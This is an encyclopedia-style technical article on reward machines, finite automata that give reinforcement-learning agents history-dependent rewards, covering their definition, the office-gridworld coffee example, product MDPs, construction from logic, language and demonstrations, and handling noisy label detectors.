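# Reward machines: specifying reinforcement-learning rewards as finite automata, and building them from formal specifications, natural language and demonstrations

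## What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the automaton takes as input the high-level events that have just occurred, such as a robot picking up coffee or reaching the office, then updates its state and outputs a reward. Because its state depends on earlier events, the same event can earn different rewards at different times. Four researchers in Toronto introduced the idea in 2018, and others have since applied it to planning, robotics and teams of agents. A designer can use a reward machine to describe a task with several stages. The learning program also has access to those stages, which it would not have with an ordinary reward function.

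### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment whose workings it does not know in advance. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP, written ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of environment states and A the set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function r(s, a, s′) attaches a number to that step. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's goal is a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, the expected value of

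r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 0.9³ (about 0.73) if it arrives on the fourth step and 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) if it arrives on the sixth. Discounting therefore favours short routes even when the reward function does not include time.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the environment reached that state.

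A programmer has to write the reward function for both real and simulated robots. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why this is hard. The state may be represented in terms the programmer doesn't think in, such as raw pixels instead of doors and cups. The behaviour to be rewarded may also extend over time, such as opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door again.

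### Why position alone cannot reward a coffee delivery

The second difficulty shows up in very small problems. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines with the office gridworld, an example that later papers still use. The agent moves in four directions on a grid. Some cells hold a coffee station, one is a mail room and one is the office. Others hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them, and four more are marked A, B, C and D. The task is to bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration.

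Suppose the environment state is only the agent's cell. An agent that steps from a corridor cell into the office should earn 1 if it has coffee, because this step completes the delivery, and 0 if it doesn't. But s, a and s′ are identical in the two cases, so r(s, a, s′) has the same value in both.

Giving a small reward at the coffee station and a larger one at the office does not fix this. The agent could still collect reward without making a delivery, by walking straight to the office or by stepping on and off the coffee station for the whole episode. A penalty for standing on a decoration depends only on the agent's position, but if breaking a decoration forfeits the delivery bonus, the bonus depends on whether the agent broke one earlier. A reward that depends on the history, and not only on the latest state, action and next state, is non-Markovian.

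The policy has the same problem as the reward. In the corridor between the coffee station and the office, the agent should first move towards the coffee and later towards the office. A policy whose only input is the agent's cell cannot make that switch.

One solution is to add variables to the environment state by hand, such as "has coffee" and "has broken something". This works, but somebody has to redo it for each task. In *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan note that a Markovian reward is hard to write for a version of the task with both coffee and mail without task-specific changes to the states.

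Programmers can also keep the memory inside the reward code. McIlraith (2021), one of the inventors of reward machines, showed such code in the talk *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, for a patrol task in which the agent must visit A, B, C and D in order. The function keeps a global variable, `count`, which starts at 0. Reaching A when `count` is 0 sets it to 1, reaching B when it is 1 sets it to 2, and so on. Reaching D when it is 3 resets it to 0 and returns a reward of 1, and every other call returns 0. McIlraith then redrew the code as an automaton that gives the same rewards and has four states, one for each value of `count`. An agent that can only call the code receives zeros and an occasional 1. With access to the automaton, it can also see that the task has four stages and which one it is in.

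### The definition

A reward machine needs a vocabulary to work with. This is a set P of propositions, each a named event or condition that is true or false at every step. For the office gridworld, P = {coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C, D}, and each proposition is true when the agent is at a place of that kind. A labelling function

L: S × A × S → 2ᴾ

maps each step in the environment to the set of propositions true at that step. Here 2ᴾ stands for the set of all subsets of P, of which there are 256 when P has eight members. The sequence of sets that one run produces is its label trace.

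The current standard definition comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a longer treatment that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2022. A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the initial one;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, which end the episode (F is empty for a task that never ends);
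- δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F is the state-transition function, which takes the current machine state and the current label and gives the next machine state;
- δᵣ is the state-reward function, which comes in two forms.

In the general form, δᵣ assigns each machine state u a reward function over S × A × S, which determines the agent's reward while the machine is in u. In the simple form, δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ maps the machine state and the label to a number.

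Most examples need only the simple form. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed the general form for a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints, which received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty at every step for using force. The penalty is quadratic in the applied forces, which vary continuously, so a finite list of propositions cannot represent it exactly.

Both forms correspond to standard objects in automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the most familiar kind of finite automaton, reads a finite sequence of inputs and then accepts or rejects it. A Moore machine instead produces an output at every step, determined by its current state. A Mealy machine attaches its outputs to transitions, so each output depends on the input just read as well as the state. Apart from terminal states, a general reward machine is a Moore machine whose outputs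 are reward functions, and a simple reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are numbers.

Although the two forms attach rewards in different places, the simple form is a special case of the general one. Given a simple machine, let the reward function at state u compute the label L(s, a, s′) and return the reward that the simple machine would give for that label in u. The two machines then pass through the same states and give the same rewards on every run.

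A simple machine thus deterministically turns a sequence of labels into a sequence of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that this excludes noisy rewards, which are common, and proposes a generalisation to cover them.

### The coffee machine at work

The machine for the coffee task has two ordinary states. In u₀ the agent still has to fetch coffee, and in u₁ it has the coffee and must deliver it. The machine also has two terminal states, called "done" and "broken" here. In the conditions below, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

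| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | broken | 0 |
| u₀ | ¬coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office ∧ ¬decoration | done | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | broken | 0 |
| u₁ | ¬office ∧ ¬decoration | u₁ | 0 |

Each condition covers many labels, so the designer does not have to list all 256 subsets for each state. But the designer must ensure that every possible label satisfies exactly one condition per state. If a label satisfies two conditions with different outcomes, or none, δᵤ is not a function.

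Small differences in the conditions can matter. In the 2018 drawing of this machine, the edge that gives a reward of 1 requires only "office", so an agent that broke a decoration as it entered the office would still earn the reward. The two versions behave identically in this gridworld because no cell is both an office and a decoration, but they might differ in a gridworld that has such a cell.

In one stretch of the grid, the coffee station, a corridor cell and the office lie in a row, with a decoration on the far side of the coffee station. The agent starts next to the corridor cell. In the first run, it enters the office before fetching the coffee, then completes the task. In the second, it fetches the coffee but continues past the station onto the decoration.

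| Run and step | Environment event | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 1 | enters the corridor cell | ∅ | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| Success, 2 | enters the office from the corridor | {office} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| Success, 3 | returns to the corridor | ∅ | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| Success, 4 | reaches the coffee station | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| Success, 5 | returns to the corridor | ∅ | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
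| Success, 6 | enters the office from the corridor | {office} | u₁ → done | 1 |
| Failure, 1 | enters the corridor cell | ∅ | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| Failure, 2 | reaches the coffee station | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| Failure, 3 | steps on the decoration | {decoration} | u₁ → broken | 0 |

Steps 2 and 6 of the successful run are identical in the environment: they have the same cell, action, next cell and label. The reward is 0 at step 2 and 1 at step 6 because the machine was in u₀ at step 2 and in u₁ at step 6. With γ = 0.9, the run has a return of about 0.59. Without the early visit to the office, it would have taken four steps and had a return of about 0.73.

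The failed run has a return of 0, the same as standing still, so under this machine an agent that breaks a decoration loses only the chance of a delivery. To make breakage worse than idleness, a designer has to put a negative reward on the edges into "broken". Alechina and Logan use −∞ on those edges in their version.

### The product MDP

Reinforcement-learning algorithms expect an MDP, and an environment with a non-Markovian reward is not one. The remedy is to pair each environment state with a machine state and to treat the pair ⟨s, u⟩ as the state of a larger process, the product MDP. Its actions and discount factor are those of the environment. For a simple machine in a non-terminal state u, its transitions and rewards are

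p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there, and the reward is zero from then on. For a general machine, δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) replaces the right-hand side of the second line.

In the first line, the only randomness comes from the environment. Once the environment has moved from s to s′, the labelling function determines the label, and the label and u together determine the next machine state. In the second line, the reward depends only on u and the current step. Earlier events can affect the reward only through u, which is now part of the state, so the reward is Markovian over pairs (s, u) even though it was not Markovian over environment states.

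In the successful run above, step 2 goes from ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ to ⟨office, u₀⟩, and step 6 goes from ⟨corridor, u₁⟩ to ⟨office, done⟩. These are different transitions, so an ordinary reward function can give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A policy π(a | ⟨s, u⟩) can likewise direct the agent towards the coffee station at ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ and towards the office at ⟨corridor, u₁⟩.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product MDP as in the environment with the machine attached. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the product, provided that the agent receives the machine state along with its observation of the environment. The product grows with the number of machine states. A grid of 100 cells gives 200 non-terminal pairs with a two-state machine and 5,000 with a 50-state machine. The construction also assumes correct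 labels. If the detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and the delivery earns no reward.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers studied history-dependent reward long before reward machines. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove defined the non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) in *Rewarding Behaviors*. An NMRDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but its reward function takes the whole history ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ as input. In their motivating example, which also involves coffee, a robot should earn a reward for a delivery only if somebody had asked for it, perhaps within the last k steps.

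Nobody can write down a reward for each history, since there are infinitely many. Bacchus and colleagues instead attached numbers to a finite set of formulas in a temporal logic about the past. At each step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. To turn this into an ordinary MDP, their algorithm labels each environment state with just enough history to evaluate the formulas. This is possible because each formula splits into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. For example, "the agent has never stood on a decoration" is true now exactly when it was true one step ago and the agent is not standing on a decoration now, so the label only needs to record whether it was true one step ago.

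The machine state serves as that added label. Bacchus and colleagues computed policies for environments with known transition probabilities, and their algorithm derived the labels from the formulas. By 2018 several groups were doing something similar in reinforcement learning. They translated a logical formula into an automaton, rewarded the agent when the automaton reached an accepting state, and ran a standard algorithm on the product of the automaton and the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues made the automaton itself the reward function, allowed any reward on any transition, and gave the agent access to the automaton's structure so that learning algorithms could use it.

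The definition has changed since 2018, when reward machines had no terminal states, the labelling function looked only at the environment state, and each pair of machine states had its own reward function. A year later, Camacho and colleagues let labels also depend on the previous state and the action, which makes it easier to label events that involve a change, such as a movement. The journal version added terminal states and moved the reward functions from transitions to machine states. This loses no expressive power and needs fewer reward functions, one per state instead of one per transition. For machines that output only numbers, though, putting rewards on transitions can be more compact, because a Mealy machine (rewards on transitions) sometimes needs fewer states than a Moore machine (rewards on states) to produce the same rewards.

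Recent papers mostly use number-valued machines but differ in the details. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses the simple form given above. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) attaches the number to a pair of machine states, so two labels that lead from u to the same u′ must give the same reward. A designer who wants different rewards has to split u′ in two. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives each environment state exactly one proposition where others use a set, which is no less expressive as long as each possible set counts as one symbol. State counts from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

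### What a machine can be built from

The inventors specified their example machines directly, as graphs with conditions on the edges. This is slow and error-prone for larger tasks, so researchers have developed ways to derive machines from formal specifications, natural language and demonstrations.

A reward machine can be built from a formal specification, a description in ordinary language, or expert demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a competent agent or person. Camacho and colleagues showed how to translate regular expressions and several variants of linear temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until") into a DFA, and then how to turn the DFA into a reward machine by adding rewards. In Parac and Ardon's system, a large language model writes the machine from a sentence or two about the task. Shehab and colleagues infer a machine from the behaviour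 of an agent that already acts optimally, without seeing the rewards it earned or the machine states it passed through.

All three methods depend on a vocabulary of propositions that something can detect. Camacho and colleagues rely on the programmer to choose the vocabulary and, where necessary, build the labelling function. Shehab and colleagues hide the rewards from their algorithm but let it observe the propositions. In Parac and Ardon's system, the language model generates the propositions, and a second model detects which of them hold in each image. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, a later paper by Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), comes closest to an exception. Its method learns the labelling function and the machine together from sequences of environment states, so far only in small gridworlds. The resulting vocabulary consists of numbered symbols that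 a person would have to interpret.

The vocabulary also limits what a machine can reward. A simple machine gives the same rewards to any two runs with the same label trace, even if the runs differ in other ways. If P had no proposition for decorations, an agent that trampled them all on its way to the office would earn the same reward as one that walked around them in the same number of steps.

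## Choosing the propositions and detecting them

A designer has to choose the propositions before drawing the machine. As the decoration example showed, a simple machine gives the same rewards to two runs with the same label trace. If those runs should earn different rewards, the designer must add a proposition, because adding machine states won't help. A general machine can still reward the runs differently for what happens at the current step, but its state records only the history captured by the labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, state formally that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended.

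Suppose the office gridworld has two coffee stations, and only one serves the decaf the office ordered. "Coffee" is true at both, so a run that delivers the wrong drink can have the same trace as one that delivers the right drink. The designer needs a new proposition, "decaf", and a way to detect it.

### How fine the propositions should be

Including a proposition for every cell of the grid to avoid gaps would turn the edge conditions into long lists of cells and make the machine useless on another map. Each proposition also needs its own detector and doubles the number of possible labels.

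Properties that can be combined often make better propositions. GeoGrid, a test environment from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, is an 8 × 8 grid with six objects: a triangle and a circle in each of red, green and blue. Its vocabulary has five propositions, one for each colour and shape, and "red ∧ triangle" picks out the red triangle. Combinations of these five propositions can express 2³², or about 4.3 billion, logically distinct conditions.

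The designer also has to consider which propositions a detector can recognize. Parac and Ardon, whose detector works from images, found that their method performed best with propositions that correspond to visually unambiguous states.

### Why the labelling function is part of the specification

The labelling function gives a condition such as "coffee ∧ ¬decoration" its meaning in the environment. If the coffee detector responds whenever the agent is near the station, the agent can earn the delivery reward without picking up a cup. Checking only the machine would not reveal this mistake, because it is in the labelling function.

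An experiment in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much of a task can be left to the labelling function. A simulated robot car is given the name of one of 18 colours and must touch the pillar of that colour, then enter a portal. One proposition is true when the car is within range of the target pillar, and others cover the two wrong pillars. The machine has six states and does not mention colour, so the labelling function has to determine which pillar matches the name. If each colour had its own proposition instead, the detectors would not depend on the instruction, but the designer would need a different machine for each colour name.

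### Writing or training a detector

In a simulator, the labelling function can be a few lines of code that compare the agent's coordinates with a list of coffee stations, or a drawer's position with a threshold. This code makes no detection errors, but it uses variables that a robot with a camera does not have, and somebody must write it for each environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) give this manual work as a reason for replacing labels with conditions on the raw observations, written into the machine itself.

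The alternative is to record some runs, label every step and train a classifier to predict the labels. Its accuracy varies between propositions. Parac and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on 1,000 random episodes in the office gridworld. The average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and is lowered by both false alarms and misses, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. With these detectors, even an agent that had the correct hand-written machine settled on suboptimal behaviour. A pretrained vision-language model can sometimes replace the classifier. Li and colleagues found GPT-4o nearly as effective as a purpose-trained model on a simulated road.

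### Ground-Compose-Reinforce

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* uses trained detectors to let an agent learn new tasks without any outside reward. It first trains a labelling function on a fixed set of runs with correct labels at every step. A user can then supply any reward machine over the same vocabulary. As the agent practises, the trained function labels each new state, and the machine updates its state and outputs a reward for the agent to learn from. The agent never sees a true label or a true reward during practice.

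These rewards may be too rare to learn from. A robot arm that moves at random almost never opens a drawer and lifts out a box. The method therefore uses the labelled runs a second time, to estimate how close each state is to making each proposition true. For a proposition x, the value V_x(s) is the expected discounted reward for reaching a state where x is true, with a reward of 1 on arrival. If the agent can reliably get there in k steps, V_x(s) = γᵏ. The method learns one such value function for each proposition and one for its negation, and combines them to estimate the value of longer conditions:

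V_{φ∧ψ}(s) ≈ min(V_φ(s), V_ψ(s))

V_{φ∨ψ}(s) ≈ max(V_φ(s), V_ψ(s))

The next step is to estimate how much each machine state is worth, ignoring where the agent is. The method treats every edge as one action and repeatedly applies

v(u) = max over edges of γ_RM · (r + v(u′))

until the values settle. The discount γ_RM is heavier than γ because crossing an edge takes many steps. In GeoGrid, γ is 0.97 and γ_RM is 0.97¹⁰ (about 0.74), as if each edge took ten steps. The last formula combines the two estimates. For edges from u to u′ with condition φ and reward r,

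V(s, u) ≈ max over edges of V_φ(s) · (r + γ · v(u′))

At each step, the agent receives the machine's reward plus a bonus based on the change in V. This is a form of potential-based shaping, whose standard bonus, γV(s′, u′) − V(s, u), is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Dropping the γ loses this guarantee, but the researchers found that it worked significantly better in every case.

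The minimum never underestimates a conjunction, but it can overestimate one. Suppose the agent must reach a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one. The nearest red object is a circle two steps away, the nearest triangle is a green one three steps away, and the red triangle is eight steps away. The true value of "red ∧ triangle" is 0.97⁸, or 0.78, but the estimate is the smaller of 0.97² and 0.97³, which is 0.91. This raises V(s, u) from 0.41 to 0.48, and the agent can earn a bonus for approaching two objects it does not need. The minimum even gives a high value to conditions that can't be true together, provided each is easy to reach separately. The maximum never overestimates a disjunction, but it can underestimate one. If a coin toss decides x at every step, "x or not x" is true at once, but the agent may have to wait for either one alone. The formula for V(s, u) also ignores the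 chance that the agent sets off a different edge before the intended one, for example by crossing a forbidden cell.

The researchers tested the method in GeoGrid and in DrawerWorld, a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. For GeoGrid they collected 5,000 runs of 100 random steps each. For DrawerWorld they recorded 350 runs by steering the gripper themselves, deliberately handling at most one box per run. They then trained a new policy for each task and scored it with the true labels, averaging over five training runs.

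| Task | Best return in the recorded runs | Full method | Without the shaping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GeoGrid: the same sequence, as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects, in colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GeoGrid: three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| DrawerWorld: hold up the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
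| DrawerWorld: find and lift the green box | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recorded run had done this. Methods that learned from the same runs without breaking the tasks into propositions did badly. A network that predicted each task's rewards directly, and had been told the tasks in advance, led to policies with returns of zero or below on every task. The researchers attribute its failure in GeoGrid to the scarcity of successful runs in the data. Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs far fewer successful runs because it only has to learn what "red" and "triangle" look like, and the reward machine specifies how they combine into a task.

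These results depend on good labels. Hand-written code labelled the recorded runs in both environments, although people could label them instead. During practice, the method treats every output of the trained labelling function as correct, so the agent may learn to go wherever the function is wrong.

### Learning to label from rewards alone

A designer with no labelled runs may still be able to observe rewards. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco proposed a method for this case in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024). The designer knows the machine but not how to detect its symbols, so a neural network assigns each environment state s a probability pⱼ for each symbol j. The machine's state becomes a row of probabilities q, and its transitions become one table Tⱼ per symbol, whose entries give the probability of moving from each machine state to each other one. At every step,

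qₜ = Σⱼ pⱼ · (qₜ₋₁ Tⱼ)

and a further table R turns qₜ into a predicted reward. Every operation is differentiable, so the difference between predicted and observed rewards can train the network. If an episode of "egg, then pickaxe, then door" ends in a reward, for example, training favours labels in which those three symbols occurred in that order.

Dewidar and Umili (2025) removed the assumption of a known machine in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. Their method learns the tables T and R along with the network. A temperature setting pushes the entries towards 0 or 1, so that the result behaves more like an ordinary automaton. The user has to choose only the numbers of symbols and machine states.

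They tested the method on navigation tasks in which the agent observed either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 colour image, and compared it with recurrent neural networks, which carry a learned summary of the past from step to step. Over five runs per task, the new method generally earned more reward. The difference was largest when the agent had to avoid certain items, which the researchers attribute to the immediate negative reward for touching one. Results were almost the same with 5 machine states as with 30. But in every experiment they set the number of symbols to the true number, 5, which a designer without a vocabulary would not know.

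This approach also requires the environment to provide the true rewards already, so it can uncover the structure of an existing reward but can't specify a new one, as a designer needs to. The symbols are unnamed, and swapping two of them in both the network and the tables leaves every prediction unchanged, so a person has to work out what each one means.

Training on many known tasks at once gives more information about the symbols. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train one labelling network across many formulas in linear temporal logic, using only a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Neural reward machines struggle with such sparse rewards on a single task. With many tasks, agents performed nearly as well as those given the true labels, including on formulas they had not trained on. The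 method assumes exactly one symbol is true at each step.

### How label errors accumulate

Small error rates matter because the machine reads a label at every step. Suppose it is waiting in u₀ for coffee, and the detector reports coffee by mistake on 1% of steps. If the errors are independent, the probability that the machine advances falsely within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 500 steps, the limit that Parac and colleagues set for an episode of this task, it is above 99%. An error rate of 0.1% would still cause a false advance in almost 10% of 100-step runs.

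False reports are particularly harmful because the coffee task's reward machine has no edge from u₁ back to u₀. After a false advance to u₁, it rewards the agent for reaching the office without coffee. A missed report is easier to correct because the agent can visit the station again.

When an event is rare, a large share of even an accurate detector's reports of it can be wrong. Parac and colleagues give the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time in both kinds of cell. If the agent visited every cell once, the sensor would produce on average 1.98 correct reports of coffee and 1.06 false ones. The probability that a report of coffee is correct is therefore only 1.98/3.04, or 0.65.

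### Tracking a belief over machine states

Instead of committing to one machine state, an agent can keep a belief over machine states, which is a probability for each possible current state. Let bₜ(u) be the belief in u after step t, and let Pₜ(σ) be the probability that σ is the true label at that step, given the detector's output. The update that Li and colleagues call independent belief updating is

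bₜ(u′) = Σ_u Σ_σ bₜ₋₁(u) · Pₜ(σ) · [δᵤ(u, σ) = u′]

where the square bracket is 1 if the label σ takes the machine from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. In words, the belief in u′ is the total probability of all the ways to arrive there.

In the coffee task, suppose the agent goes to a cell where the probability of coffee is 0.65, and then to one where the probability of an office is 0.9. If we ignore decorations and all other errors, the belief changes as follows.

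| Step | u₀ (no coffee yet) | u₁ (has coffee) | done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible coffee, 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Possible office, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.065 | 0.585 |

An agent that treated any probability above 0.5 as certain would conclude that it had finished. The belief still leaves a 35% chance that it never had any coffee. An agent whose policy receives this belief along with the environment state can learn, for example, to try another coffee station first.

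Cut-offs are also hard to choose. In a test by Parac and colleagues, where a detection was correct with probability 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well. A cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, and the system could not learn the task.

### When the same error repeats

The update treats each reading as independent evidence, but a detector that misjudges a cell once will often misjudge it again. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one cell, it puts the probability of gold at 0.3. After it digs there once, its belief that it has gold is correctly 0.3. After k digs, the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 for two digs and 0.97 for ten. The true probability is still 0.3, because the cell either yields gold every time or never does.

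The 63% figure above depends on the same assumption of independence. If a detector's errors are instead confined to 1% of the cells, a false advance occurs every time the agent enters one of those cells and never elsewhere. An agent that learns from rewards based on its own labels then has a reason to seek those cells out.

Li and colleagues were the first to study these problems for reward machines in deep reinforcement learning generally. They treat the task as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. The hidden state is the pair of environment state and machine state. They proved that the choice of detector does not change which behaviour is optimal, although it can make that behaviour easier to learn. What the agent needs is the probability of each machine state given everything it has observed, and they compared three ways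 of estimating it:

- *Naive* tracking takes the detector's most likely label as correct and moves the machine accordingly.
- *Independent belief updating* uses the formula above.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* trains a model, such as a recurrent network, to predict the machine state directly from the whole history. It can learn that a second reading of the same cell adds nothing.

Even with an ideal detector, only temporal dependency modelling can give the right probabilities in every partially observable environment. In the counterexample for independent updating, a hidden condition is equally likely to be true or false and doesn't change during an episode. If it is true, the machine moves to u₁ and stays there. After one uninformative observation, the belief in u₁ is correctly 0.5. The next observation reveals that the condition was false all along, so the belief should drop to 0. The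 independent updating formula can't lower it, because no edge leads from u₁ to another state.

The experiments covered the gold task, a road with a traffic light, a kitchen with three chores and the coloured pillars. For the last three, the researchers trained the detectors on 2,000 random episodes per environment, labelled with the true propositions and machine states. In the traffic and kitchen tasks, they kept training the detectors while the agents learned. The agents often exploited weaknesses in the tracking method.

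| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | digs in the same places repeatedly | digs in several places |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders about outside | enters and does the chores |

In the traffic task, the agent's only camera faces forward, so the agent can't see the light when reversing. The light is less likely to be red than not, so naive tracking always records no violation. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one in three chance of being done from the start, but the agent can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating counts this chance again at every step. After ten steps outside, it gives each chore a 98% probability of being done, so the agent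 has no reason to enter. Naive tracking succeeds in this task partly by luck, because it treats every chore as not done, which sends the agent inside.

Temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent with the true labels in all four environments. It also predicted the machine state more accurately than the other two methods on 100 test runs in each environment. Agents that relied on memory and ignored the machine made little progress in any environment. In the pillar task, all three tracking methods produced good policies, apparently because the agent could remove any doubt by driving closer to a pillar. Temporal dependency modelling is the most demanding of the three methods because it needs training data with true machine states for each new machine. All the agents also received the true rewards during training, which a designer with only a noisy detector can't provide.

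### Later changes to belief tracking

Parac and colleagues compute the reward from the belief itself, giving the agent the expected reward over all the transitions the machine might have made. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, this equals the increase in the belief in success minus the increase in the belief in failure. In the coffee example, the agent would receive 0.585 on reaching the possible office.

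Errors can still accumulate under this scheme. With noisy sensors for both coffee and the office, a little belief moved to the success state at every step. Because episodes ended once the terminal states held half the belief, some could end too early even with a correct hand-written machine. Parac and colleagues also kept the independent update. In their worked example, three readings of the same cell raise the belief in having coffee from 0.65 to 0.96, but they report that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

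Parac and Ardon changed the update to multiply each possible transition by two further quantities: the probability P(σ | u) of the true label σ when the machine is in u, and the probability that the detector would produce its actual output if σ were true. They then rescale the beliefs to add up to 1. Suppose the belief is split equally between "drawer locked" and "drawer unlocked". A locked drawer can't be open, and an unlocked one is open half the time. The detector reports "open" for 90% of open drawers and 10% of closed ones. A report of "open" has a probability of 0.1 if the drawer is locked and 0.5 if it is unlocked, so the belief in "locked" falls from 0.5 to 0.17. If P(σ | u) were the same in every machine state, the new update would reduce to the old one, with detector probabilities calculated by Bayes' rule. The improvement comes from knowing which labels are possible at each stage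 and which propositions occur together. The update still treats detector errors at successive steps as independent.

The change made no clear difference in GeoGrid or in a 3D collection task, where the image-based labels were reliable. It made a large difference in some tasks with a simulated robot arm. The table gives success rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot task | Naive | Independent updating | New update | True labels |
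|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating did no better than naive tracking on any of the four. When Parac and Ardon randomly flipped 2% of the labels in GeoGrid, success on the six-object task was 0.79 with the new update and 0.55 with naive tracking. On the task with forbidden triangles, success was 0.85 with the new update and 0.70 with naive tracking.

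The only large remaining gap is in the closing task. No other task requires the detector to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, the states it labelled least reliably. The update also needs every detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. Parac and Ardon estimated these from runs with known labels, so their method still requires some labelled data.

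## Deciding whether a finite machine can express the task

After choosing the propositions, the designer has to check that a reward machine can express the task. The machine stores information about the past in a finite number of states, and some tasks need more memory than that. Other objectives can't be expressed even with extra memory.

### What finitely many states can remember

A general reward machine needs only one state to express any Markovian reward. The designer assigns the whole reward function r(s, a, s′) to u₀, and the machine never leaves that state. One state is also enough for a simple reward machine if its labels distinguish any two steps with different rewards.

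Automata theory provides a test for whether a simple reward machine can express a history-dependent reward. Two label traces belong to the same class if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after either of them. The machine can be in the same state after traces from one class, but it must be in different states after traces from different classes. A simple reward machine therefore exists exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest one has one state per class. The unfinished traces of the coffee task fall into two classes, those with coffee and those without. A set of traces that a finite automaton can recognise is called a regular language, so papers often describe reward machines as limited to regular tasks.

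### Returning as many items as you took

Suppose an agent borrows items from a store. It should earn a reward of 1 if it has returned every item when it leaves, and 0 if it has not. The propositions are "take", "return" and "exit", and at most one is true at each step.

No finite machine gives these rewards for every number of items. The agent can take 0, 1, 2, …, n items, which makes n + 1 possible runs. A machine with only n states must be in the same state after two of these runs, with i and j items (i < j). If the agent then returns i items and exits, the machine gives the same reward in both runs. But the reward should be 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, where j − i items are still missing.

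If the agent can take at most N items, the task is easy. States u₀ to u_N record how many items are outstanding, "take" moves the machine up one state, "return" moves it down one, and "exit" pays 1 only in u₀. This takes N + 1 states, and the argument above shows that no smaller machine will do. (An agent could earn this reward by leaving at once. Requiring it to take at least one item adds a state.)

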